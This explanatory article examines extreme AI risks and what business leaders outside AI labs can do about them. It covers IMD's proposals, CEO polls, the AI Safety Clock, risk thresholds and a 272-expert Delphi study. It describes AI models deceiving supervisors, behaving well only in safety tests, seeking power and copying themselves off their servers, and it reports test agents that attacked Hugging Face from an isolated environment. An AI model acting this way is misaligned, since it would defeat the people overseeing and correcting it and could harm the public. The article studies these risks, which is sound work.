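# Extreme AI risks and what business leaders can do to reduce them

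## What is the argument that business leaders should act on extreme AI risks?

Extreme AI risks are risks that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause, or help people cause, harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption of society. Most writing about them addresses the laboratories that build AI and the governments that might regulate it. Since 2023, some business-school professors and advisers have argued that leaders of other companies, in retail, banking, energy or manufacturing, should act on them too. IMD, a business school in Lausanne, published an early and explicit version of this argument in June 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

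### AI systems and the companies behind them

A general-purpose model is an AI system that can do many kinds of work, such as drafting text, writing software, translating and answering questions. Developers train it on very large amounts of text, code and images. Familiar examples are the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Earlier AI systems mostly did one job, such as IBM's Deep Blue, which only played chess.

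An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Its operator connects a general-purpose model to tools, such as a browser, an email account or a company database, and sets it a goal. The model chooses a step, carries it out with one of the tools, and uses the result to choose the next step. Unlike a chatbot, whose mistakes take effect only when a person acts on them, an agent can itself delete a file or pay the wrong account. IMD (2026) reports that by March 2026 agents had moved from trials into ordinary corporate use. Microsoft had put them in the Windows 11 taskbar, and the logistics company DHL was using them to automate its communications.

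Companies have different roles in AI. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose models. Infrastructure providers sell what is needed to train and run models. Nvidia designs chips, Dell builds servers, and utilities such as Duke Energy supply power to data centres. Deploying companies use AI built by others, in their own work or in their products. *200 top CEOs reveal how AI is already transforming their sectors* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2024) gives examples from a meeting of chief executives. Tripadvisor, working with OpenAI, had launched a tool that turns more than a billion user reviews into travel itineraries. The head of the grocery chain Kroger said that AI modelling of its checkout lines had helped to halve checkout times.

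Some companies have more than one role. Bank of America built its own voice assistant, Erica, for a narrow set of banking questions, and its chief executive stressed that it "is not ChatGPT". Google trains frontier models and also sells Meta access to its chips. But the roles carry different powers. A frontier developer decides whether to train a more capable model and whether to release it, while a supermarket chain decides which model to buy and what to let it do.

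### The warnings of May 2023

In late May 2023 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several non-profit organisations published the paper *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyber-attacks or manipulating people. The threshold for an "extreme" risk given above comes from their paper. Besides deaths and economic damage, they counted harm to the social and political order, such as war between states and the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments.

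The researchers asked four things of companies that develop models. Developers should decide responsibly whether and how to train a new model that shows early signs of risk, and whether, when and how to deploy it. They should also give stakeholders information that helps them reduce the risks, and protect dangerous models with strong information security.

A much shorter warning, only one sentence long, followed within days. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it named no measures. The signatories included Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; senior executives of Google and Microsoft; and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI. The statement carried weight with a business audience because some of its signatories were selling the technology it warned about.

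Other experts rejected the warning. As Taylor reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He argued that AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". A reader who accepts his view of the technology can still doubt that companies would notice the danger in time and then give up the product.

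### The IMD article

On 5 June 2023 the business school IMD published *What business leaders must do to avoid extreme AI risks*, by Michael Watkins and Ralf Weissbeck. Watkins teaches leadership at IMD. Weissbeck is a former chief information officer of the staffing company Adecco, and he led the shipping company Maersk's recovery from a 2017 ransomware attack that shut down 49,000 devices and 7,000 servers.

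"Extreme AI risks and what business leaders can do to reduce them" accepts the researchers' claim that the risks are real and very large, and repeats the four policies for developers. It adds that the stakes are too high to leave other businesses out. It expects businesses to be the "focal point" for putting many AI models to work, and to invest in models and applications of their own. It therefore concludes that business leaders must understand the risks and make sure their organisations do not contribute to them, and it recommends action in three areas.

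The first is help for governments and academia. Companies should join public debate on AI risk, share their practical experience with policymakers, and support university research through sponsorship, internships or access to data. Watkins and Weissbeck want the resulting policies to be effective and also "beneficial for the business sector". These aims can conflict, because a rule that delays the release of a dangerous model may also delay products that a company is waiting to buy. Watkins and Weissbeck don't say which aim should then take priority.

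They next ask companies to select and audit their AI suppliers. A buyer should look for robust security, ethical guidelines and a proven record of regulatory compliance, and should require suppliers to demonstrate their commitment to safety. After the purchase, it should keep auditing the supplier's development practices, data handling and adherence to standards. In June 2023, suppliers had few AI-specific rules to comply with. EU lawmakers approved their version of an AI law nine days after the article appeared, and, as Taylor noted, officials still had to work out the details before it could take effect.

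The remaining recommendation concerns internal procedures, tools and training. A company should write an AI ethics policy that covers transparency, fairness, privacy and security. It should assess risks, test and validate its systems, and set up oversight throughout development. It should also train employees to work safely with AI and give them tools to monitor it. Much of this is ordinary good practice in information technology and would be worth doing even without extreme risks. Fairness and privacy have little direct connection with mass casualties or the loss of political control.

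### The missing step

Watkins and Weissbeck say that their measures contribute to "the broader global effort", but they do not explain how a company that builds no models changes the probability of a catastrophe. The four policies for developers act at the point where a dangerous capability first appears. A retailer's ethics policy is far removed from that point, and someone has to show how the two are connected.

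Business leaders might be able to reduce extreme AI risks through their purchasing. If enough customers refuse to buy from careless developers, those developers lose revenue and have a reason to change. This works only if buyers can tell careful developers from careless ones, enough of them act, and the lost sales outweigh whatever the developers gain by moving fast. A single retailer that switches supplier mostly moves its own business from one frontier developer to another. Buyers also can't judge from a supplier's good record on data handling whether its next model could help someone build a weapon.

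Companies are also connected to these risks through their own systems, because an AI agent can do damage only where somebody has given it access, and the companies that deploy agents grant much of that access. Sonnenfeld and Tian report that Anne Neuberger, then the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber matters, made a version of this point at a Yale meeting of chief executives in June 2024. She said that private companies own and operate most American critical infrastructure and have connected it to the internet in ways that are not secure enough. Before anyone used AI in water systems, pipelines or railways, she wanted openness about training data, adversarial testing of the models, a human in the loop for key decisions, and tests before a model is connected to an operational system. This supplies a good part of the step missing from the IMD article's argument for a pipeline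 operator, but much less of it for a travel website.

Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, objected at the same meeting that cybersecurity rules put the costs on businesses that use the internet rather than on providers and developers. He expected compliance costs to keep growing without improving security. His objection also applies to AI, because if a fault is cheapest to fix in the model itself, asking thousands of customers to guard against it separately is a poor substitute.

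Companies can also act through politics and research funding, as the first IMD recommendation suggests. A company that doesn't build AI may have as much to offer here as one that does, because legislators listen to employers and universities need money. The effect depends on what the company asks for and what it funds, which Watkins and Weissbeck don't specify.

The article also moves between two standards. The modest one is that a company should not make matters worse, and the more ambitious one is that companies should mitigate the danger to society. A firm can meet the modest standard by keeping AI away from anything hazardous, but the overall risk may barely change. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, doubts that corporate governance can contain catastrophic risk even inside the companies that build the models. If he is right, the ambitious standard is even harder for other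 companies to meet.

### What chief executives say about the danger

A week after the IMD article, the Yale Chief Executive Leadership Institute polled 119 chief executives on whether AI could destroy humanity. Egan reported the results for CNN in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*. In the poll, 34% said AI could do so in ten years and 8% said it could in five. The other 58% said this could never happen and that they were "not worried". Respondents included the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, the management professor who heads the institute, called the findings "pretty dark and alarming".

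A separate question asked whether people were overstating the potential catastrophe, and 42% said yes while 58% said no. If all 119 people answered both questions, at least 16% (about 19 people) said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that talk of catastrophe was not overstated. Those answers are hard to reconcile. Some people may have had a smaller catastrophe in mind for the second question, and others may have answered quickly.

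The first question, as Egan reports it, asked what AI could do, so respondents who put the chance at one in a thousand could give the same answer as those who put it at one in three. It also had no suitable option for somebody who expected the danger in thirty years. Only 13% of the same executives thought people were overstating AI's opportunities, so many of them were both alarmed and enthusiastic.

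Taylor notes that the summit was by invitation only, and the respondents were those who accepted and chose to vote, so their answers are weak evidence about chief executives in general. The organisers had also drawn their attention to AI. The blog post *Yale CEO Summit June 2023* (2023) gives the theme as "Genuine Intelligence on Artificial Intelligence", with a subtitle about vague threats, hopes and hype. Parts of the business press still drew broad conclusions from the poll. An article in the magazine Entrepreneur called the risk of extinction "a business issue" and described the Yale respondents as realists who were calling for a balanced approach to AI. But the questions that Egan reported were about danger and opportunity, so a respondent could call AI deadly without endorsing any course of action.

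Chief Executive's *New Polls Suggest Big-Company CEOs Rethinking Digital Regulation* reports polls from Yale's online summit of 200 chief executives in June 2024. The polls dealt with technology older than AI. About 85% favoured stronger regulation of social media, and 96% thought that Section 230, the American law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post, was obsolete. These executives were willing to let the state regulate technology companies, at least those they did not run.

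Yale polled executives about severe AI risk again in September 2026. On 14 September President Trump wrote that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX", as quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. Later that week Yale gathered several dozen executives in Washington, and 93% said the president was wrong to dismiss the catastrophic potential of AI as a hoax, according to jabarpos.id's *Ancaman AI Bukan Hoaks Ini Kata Bos Besar*, an Indonesian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. In the same poll, 88% wanted him to raise cooperation on AI safety guidelines with China, and about three quarters expected that he would not push for shared limits. Many of those present ran businesses far from Silicon Valley, among them the toolmaker Snap-on and the glassmaker Corning.

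The 93% and the 42% from 2023 don't establish a trend, because a person can reject the word "hoax" and still consider catastrophe very unlikely. Answering the question also meant judging the president, against whom the audience had other grievances. *Most CEOs say Trump policy has harmed their businesses, new survey finds* (Axios, 2025) reports that 70 executives answered questions on White House policy at the equivalent meeting a year earlier. Many judged that policy bad for their companies but said little in public for fear of retribution. Anonymity probably made the 2026 answers more candid. The 88% may be more informative because it measures support for a specific government action.

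Larger surveys have instead covered AI's effects on executives' own companies. The Conference Board, an American business research group, surveyed 1,732 executives in late 2025. In its report *CEO and C-Suite ESG Priorities for 2026*, AI is the societal or technological factor that respondents most often expected to hurt their business, chosen by 30% of chief executives and 39% of board members. Among American chief executives, 38% chose it, according to the group's *CEOs Start 2026 on Edge, Citing Uncertainty as Top Threat* (2026). The respondents worried about uneven returns on investment, skills shortages and changing regulation. Egon Zehnder, an executive search firm, polled 843 chief executives for its 2026 study and found that 48% regard the adoption and impact of AI as an extremely critical challenge, up from 37% a year before. Half of them named investment in AI among the three most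 important changes they were making. These executives take AI very seriously, but they worry chiefly that their companies might handle it badly or too slowly.

### What advisory firms measure

Firms that sell advice on AI publish surveys with a similar focus. EY (2026), one of the four largest accounting and advisory firms, reported in September that companies were introducing autonomous AI faster than they were building controls for it. In its summary, EY lists the risks as reputational damage, cybersecurity and "shadow AI" (AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval). These are primarily risks to the client. A cybersecurity failure can spread to other companies and the public, but EY presents it as part of a gap in the client's governance.

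For *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value* (2026), IBM surveyed more than 1,600 executives in charge of AI. Three quarters said that governance, risk or compliance delays AI-driven action, while 48% said that agents already start and carry out actions across their workflows. The executives with the best business results were nearly four times as likely as the others to say they could quickly pause or redirect an AI system without disrupting operations. IBM presents this ability as a mark of good management, but it would also be useful in an emergency that reached beyond the firm.

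EY and IBM are only two of many firms, and a press release about a survey is weak evidence of what consultants tell clients in private. Neither release mentions harm on the scale that Watkins and Weissbeck had in mind.

### The AI Safety Clock

In September 2024, IMD launched the AI Safety Clock to publicise extreme AI risks. It is modelled on the Doomsday Clock, with midnight standing for catastrophe. According to IMD's *AI Safety Clock* page, the school uses it to evaluate the risk of "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", meaning highly capable AI that acts outside human control and could cause significant harm. IMD looks at how well AI systems reason ("sophistication"), how far they operate without people ("autonomy") and how much they can do in the physical world ("execution"). It also considers regulation and developers' own safety policies, which could in principle move the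 clock back.

So far every change has been towards midnight. IMD (2025) lists the first four readings, and the school announced the fifth on 16 March 2026.

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Main reasons IMD gave |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Fast progress in language models, first experiments with agents |
| December 2024 | 26 | Advances in agents, stronger Chinese models, ties between AI companies and defence |
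| February 2025 | 24 | Cheap open models such as DeepSeek, deregulation in the United States |
| September 2025 | 20 | GPT-5, company-wide use of agents, military uses |
| March 2026 | 18 | Four frontier models in 25 days, mainstream use of agents, AI in weapons and infrastructure |

The clock still stood at 18 minutes in early September 2026.

IMD bases the clock's reading on a proprietary dashboard that tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, along with desk research and expert opinion. It gives no formula for converting these inputs into minutes, so outsiders cannot recompute a reading or check whether another panel would have reached the same one from the same evidence. A minute on the clock also does not correspond to a length of time or a change in probability, so no event could show that a reading of 18 was wrong and 25 was right. IMD itself says that the clock signals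 trends and does not predict dates or events.

IMD's clock moved toward midnight by about a minute a month until February 2025, then by a little over half a minute a month until September 2025, and after that by about a third of a minute a month. IMD called the September 2025 change the largest yet. It was the largest single change, but the clock had moved faster per month before February 2025. IMD then described the model releases of the following months as "relentless", although its clock moved more slowly in those months than ever before. The clock may have slowed because the EU began enforcing its AI law, or because the experts become more reluctant to move it as it gets closer to midnight. Nobody outside IMD can tell without seeing its method.

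The written assessments that accompany the clock readings are more useful than the number, because readers can check the events they list and argue about their importance. They also show how IMD's view of responsibility has developed since 2023. The school now says that regulation alone is not enough and that all stakeholders have a critical role, "especially companies developing foundation models" such as OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet. But two of the signals it says could move the clock next are agents that run continuously across organisations with minimal human oversight and the growing role of AI in critical infrastructure. Frontier developers make such agents possible, but the companies that deploy them, such as banks and power companies, largely decide whether to run them that way.

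## Which AI risks count as extreme, and whom do experts hold responsible?

IMD doesn't specify how many deaths or how much financial damage midnight on its clock represents. Researchers and legislators have set numerical thresholds for the worst AI risks, but these range from about 50 casualties to a million deaths. An expert estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the experts counted as a catastrophe.

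### Thresholds

The threshold for extreme risk introduced earlier, from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), also requires the harm to be extremely large even relative to how widely people use the system. A chatbot that gives slightly bad advice to a hundred million people would therefore not automatically pose an extreme risk, even if the small losses add up.

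Three years later, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about "catastrophic" outcomes, defined as more than a million deaths, losses of $100 billion or more, or damage to society on a similar scale, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets much lower thresholds. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

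| Definition | Deaths | Money | Harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, "extreme" | Tens of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | War between states, widespread disempowerment, serious erosion of public discourse |
| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse, authoritarian lock-in, total surveillance |
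| SB 53, "catastrophic" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage | Not included |

The definitions also imply different dollar values for a life. Dividing each definition's financial threshold by its threshold for deaths or casualties gives about $10 million per death for Shevlane and colleagues, $20 million per casualty for SB 53, and only $100,000 per death for Saeri and colleagues. The first two figures are fairly close to the values that American agencies use when they weigh the cost of a regulation against the deaths it would prevent. At $10 million per life, Saeri and colleagues' financial threshold is equivalent to about 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of their threshold for deaths. An economic loss can therefore count as catastrophic in their study even if it is much less serious than the smallest loss of life that would count.

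A low threshold can work well in a law, because a developer that plans only for a million deaths may overlook a smaller accident that would have served as a warning. Numerical thresholds are less useful for social harm, because nobody can say exactly when public discourse has become bad enough to count as extreme.

### Nine dangerous capabilities

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, things a model might be able to do that could each contribute to mass harm. They presented the list as incomplete. Watkins and Weissbeck inaccurately described these capabilities as nine "extreme AI risks".

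1. Cyber-offence. The model finds weaknesses in software, writes code that exploits them and avoids detection once it is inside a network. An attacker could use it to cut off electricity and hospital systems in several regions at once.
2. Deception. The model builds believable falsehoods, predicts their effect and can pass for a human. It could trick an engineer with privileged access into opening the controls of a water system to an intruder.
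3. Persuasion and manipulation. The model changes what people believe and gets them to do things they would otherwise refuse to do. Propaganda of this quality could help to start mass violence or a war.
4. Political strategy. The model can plan how to gain and use influence among many competing actors. It could help a small group to take over a state and keep control of it.
5. Weapons acquisition. The model gains access to existing weapons or helps to build new ones. The shortest route to mass death is probably a pathogen that spreads from person to person, because a single release could reach the whole world.
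6. Long-horizon planning. The model carries out plans with many dependent steps and adapts them when something goes wrong. This is harmless by itself, but it could turn one successful break-in into a campaign that lasts for months.
7. AI development. The model builds new AI systems or improves existing ones for dangerous tasks. Abilities that only a few closely watched developers had could then spread to people whom nobody watches.
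8. Situational awareness. The model can tell whether its developer is training it, testing it or using it in earnest. It could behave well in every safety test and differently after release, so that the developer would release a dangerous model on the strength of misleading results.
9. Self-proliferation. The model escapes from the computers it runs on, earns money, rents computing power and runs copies of itself. LeCun's off switch in the data centre would not stop copies running elsewhere.

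According to Shevlane and colleagues, a capability becomes an extreme risk only when combined with misuse, in which a person deliberately applies it to do harm, or misalignment, in which the system itself pursues aims that its developer and users did not intend. They expect the worst scenarios to combine several capabilities, and a human helper or another AI system can supply one that the model lacks. Their rule of thumb is to assume misuse or misalignment and ask whether the model's capabilities would then be enough for extreme harm. If so, developers should treat the model as highly dangerous, however much they trust its users.

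The difference between a capability and a risk affects what a manager can do. Long-horizon planning, for example, is a capability that companies want in an AI agent that handles procurement, and it has no probability or expected loss to enter in a risk register. The buyer can't remove the capability from the model, and usually can't test for it as well as the developer can. But the buyer does decide which accounts, machines and data the model can reach and which employees may give it instructions. Managers who mistake the nine items for risks may conclude that they are all the supplier's problem, or may try to ban useful software. If they treat the items as capabilities instead, they can ask what the model could do with each one, given the access the company is about to grant.

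Shevlane and colleagues also warn that a model with dangerous capabilities can pose a risk even when its use looks harmless. The assistant on a shop's website, for example, may run on a model that can also find flaws in banking software. Rating AI only by its use, as the EU's draft law largely did at the time, would miss this risk.

They left out harm from models that perform important tasks badly, because existing tests of accuracy and reliability already address it. This kind of failure directly concerns companies that deploy AI. A hospital's faulty triage system can do serious harm without a malicious user or a misaligned model, although the harm would normally stay well below the 2023 threshold.

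### Four causes, and harms that build up slowly

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) groups the risks by cause. It refers to devastating consequences for vast numbers of people but sets no numerical threshold. It calls a catastrophe existential if humanity could never recover from it.

The category of malicious use covers people who set out to do harm. In 2022, researchers took a system that designed drugs and rewarded it for toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. This small change turned a beneficial tool into a harmful one, although someone would still have to make and release a substance to use it as a weapon.

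Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "AI race" for competition that pushes armies and companies to use AI unsafely, even though this is in nobody's interest. An ordinary business whose rivals automate may feel that it has to do the same and give up human checks that slow it down. The authors fear mass unemployment and an economy so dependent on AI that people can no longer take back the decisions they have handed over.

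Organisational risks are accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and say they can happen at organisations that deploy advanced AI as well as those that develop it. An organisation might leak a model by mistake, have it stolen, or silence employees who raise concerns.

The last category, rogue AI, corresponds to loss of control. A system might pursue a badly specified objective to an extreme, acquire different goals as its surroundings change, seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, or deceive the people who supervise it.

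Any one of the nine capabilities could become dangerous through several of these causes. A criminal, an army in an arms race or a rogue system could use the same skill at breaking into networks, and a careless laboratory could let a system with that skill escape. Developers can use the list of capabilities to decide what to test for, but choosing a remedy is easier when the cause is known. Hendrycks and colleagues propose better biosecurity and legal liability to counter malicious use, regulation and international coordination to counter a race, audits and strong information security to prevent accidents, and technical research to address rogue AI. A company that only uses AI can most clearly help where the cause is competition or poor organisation.

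Some of the harms in this literature develop without a single disastrous event. Hendrycks and colleagues treat concentration of power as a form of malicious use, in which a ruler or small group deliberately entrenches itself through surveillance and censorship. Saeri and colleagues treat it as a socioeconomic harm that can arise without malicious intent. The owners of the best AI systems earn more, buy more computing power and build better systems, and their commercial success brings political influence. Saeri and colleagues also cite Jan Kulveit and others, who argue that ordinary people have had leverage over the powerful because employers, states and cultures have always needed their labour, thinking and consent. As AI replaces those contributions, strikes, consumer choice and even votes may become less effective.

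Shevlane and colleagues excluded such structural risks because testing a model reveals little about them. Yet their definition of extreme harm includes the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments, which could come about in this way. These harms are hard for a manager to address because each automation project adds very little to them and no safeguard inside a model prevents them.

### What 272 experts estimated

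In a Delphi study, experts give their judgements anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds they see one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Saeri and colleagues, working mainly at the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. About 45% of those who gave an employer worked at universities, and nine worked for frontier AI companies.

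The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and misaligned AI. Experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the five years to 2030, for example 20 points on "minor", 40 on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic".

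They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Catastrophic outcome, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
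|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The order within the top five means little, because the averages differ by at most 0.05 points. The order also doesn't follow the chance of catastrophe. Misaligned AI is missing from the table, although the experts gave it about a 17% chance of a catastrophic outcome, higher than for false information. The intervals indicate how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far the experts as a group may be from the truth.

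Pragmatic mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. The chance of catastrophe fell by about ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities and for competitive dynamics, by nine for weapons and cyberattacks, and by eight for misaligned AI. No risk fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%. The chance was 12% for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% for power centralisation and for inequality and unemployment. Three of these five are slow social or environmental harms, which developers' safety teams can do little about.

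Companies can't tell from these falls which measures work. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and they acknowledge that experts probably imagined different policies. One panellist had in mind controls on computing power, compulsory tests before release and incident reporting. Another objected to the idea of cost-effective measures, arguing that nobody in nuclear safety cuts safety to save money. The larger falls may also partly reflect higher starting points, which left more room to fall.

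In a separate question, all the experts chose up to three risks that worried them most, and no single risk dominated. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and disinformation and influence with 22.1%.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues, who have published their data, state that the bank had no influence on how they collected, analysed, interpreted or reported it. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, two of the bank's staff also joined the panel. That is too few to have changed the averages much. The bank uses AI built by others, so it has an interest in whom the experts hold responsible, but nothing in the published material suggests that it influenced the result.

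### How far to trust the percentages

The financial threshold is the biggest problem. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot test because some risks already caused more damage than that every year. The new threshold is still easy to reach. Several panellists described the catastrophic level as $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over the five years. One of them thought that AI-assisted financial scams had already passed it. Another calculated that the threshold would be reached if a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries lost their jobs for a year, even with society as a whole flourishing.

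In this study, a catastrophe can be a pandemic that kills millions or a steady annual cost that few people would call a disaster, and the published averages combine the two. One expert could give weapons and cyberattacks a 30% chance because of expensive cybercrime, and another could give them 3% because of a possible pandemic. Both would have followed the instructions, but their average would not estimate the chance of either event. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by requiring that the harm come from a single incident.

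The experts also lacked a clear baseline for measuring harm. One asked whether to count all the harm connected with an AI system or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. The answer makes a large difference for fraud, cybercrime and unemployment, all of which exist without AI.

The experts also do not represent everyone who knows the subject. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people through the two channels they could track, and 163 of them took part. Others volunteered through a public form. People who worry about AI are more likely to answer a long survey about its risks, and participants chose their own areas of expertise. The researchers acknowledge these limits and add that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

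The 24 percentages also can't be combined, because the risks aren't independent. A person who uses AI to make a biological weapon could appear under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", and competitive dynamics is mainly a cause of other risks. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against combining the numbers as if the risks were independent. For 18 risks that each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, that method would give an 85% chance of at least one, but nobody on the panel gave such a figure.

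Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The highest is about a sixtieth of the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities. But one tournament set its threshold at 800 million deaths instead of one million and didn't count financial losses, so the comparison is unfair to the panel. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent, within a factor of ten, with estimates on forecasting platforms, but the question they cite as an example is about 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Its threshold for deaths is a thousand times lower than theirs. None of these figures is an estimate of the chance that AI will kill tens of thousands of people by 2030, which is the most useful thing to know about the risks in the 2023 definition.

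Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, said that nuclear power or aviation regulators would treat a 10% risk of catastrophe as intolerable. Engineers in those industries can draw on test data and records of past failures, whereas the panel's percentages are beliefs about events that mostly have no precedent. But even if the true risk for weapons and cyberattacks were a tenth of the panel's estimate, it would still be about 2% over five years, which few regulators would accept from a reactor. Peter Slattery, a member of the study's core team, made a more modest claim in an interview for Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. He said that the experts had identified risks worth attention now, and that the team was not predicting that they would happen.

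### The case for doubt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made one of the most developed arguments against expecting an AI catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people learned to control them. A laboratory can give a model a new ability in months, but organisations take much longer to rebuild their work around it. They move most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because managers are cautious and regulators pay attention. On this view, society has time to notice and correct problems.

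Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can prevent misuse within the model itself. A model that writes a persuasive email usually lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud. Spam filters and other later checks have more context, so they are better placed to stop fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor think social harms such as inequality and concentration of power deserve more attention than sudden catastrophes.

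Delphi panellists who work in security raised practical doubts. One wrote that the weakness usually lies in the system around a model and that nobody should expect a model to secure itself. Another expected attackers and defenders to be roughly matched once they had the same tools. This panellist thought large cyberattacks would still succeed, but societies would learn to recover from them, as people in earthquake zones learn to build and rebuild.

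The history of terrorism supports the sceptics too. Shevlane and colleagues concede that even well-resourced groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to end the world, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 13 people. Such groups lacked more than knowledge, and a model that supplies knowledge doesn't automatically supply practical skill, materials or secrecy.

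Events in 2026 have weakened parts of this case. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. In January 2026 METR estimated about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a later correction may have lowered this somewhat. By May its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, the most its tasks can reliably measure. One Delphi panellist had predicted that models would reliably complete tasks of 40 to 80 hours by 2030, and called this conservative. Reliable completion is a much stricter standard than success half the time, but growth so far is fast enough to make the prediction plausible.

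Such tests measure ability, not adoption, but the IMD and EY reports on AI agents indicate that adoption has also been quick, at least outside dangerous industries. There is also less reason to hope that operators can contain agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face from what should have been an isolated test, as OpenAI and METR reported in August.

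None of this comes close to tens of thousands of deaths. The year's evidence counts against the belief that society will have decades to adapt and that careful developers will reliably keep control. It doesn't show how a break-in would cause mass casualties, and the sceptics' argument is still strong on this step. It also doesn't justify the panel's 21%, though a reasonable reader could think that figure several times too high and still consider the risk large enough to need action.

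If the sceptics are right that the best defences against misuse lie outside the model, banks, telecoms companies and hospitals have to provide many of them.

### Who should act, and who would suffer

Saeri and colleagues reached a different conclusion about who is mainly responsible. They asked experts to rate seven kinds of actor on a five-point scale of responsibility for each of 24 risks. Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks, meaning most experts considered them highly or primarily responsible. Governments, regulators and standards bodies received similar ratings for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI without using it received 2 to 3, and AI users were rated at most moderately responsible.

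The pattern for vulnerability is nearly the reverse. Users and affected members of the public received ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly every risk, while developers typically received 3 to 4. Companies that supply computing power and data were rated least vulnerable, with a median of 2 for most risks. Slattery called the mismatch unfortunate because those best placed to reduce the risks are not those most likely to suffer from them. He concluded that laws and treaties might become necessary.

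Companies that deploy AI come somewhere in the middle. Saeri and colleagues write that the experts gave deployers, infrastructure providers and users moderate to high responsibility across many risks. This description is loose, since they elsewhere call infrastructure providers' responsibility comparatively low. The rating also combines whether an actor ought to lead, whether it has the skills and resources to act, and how far it contributes to the harm. A deployer might receive a 4 because it could prevent the harm or because it helps to cause it, and readers can't tell which from the number. Many companies also belong to more than one group. A bank that builds a customer service tool on another company's model is a deployer, and when its staff use an unmodified chatbot it is a user.

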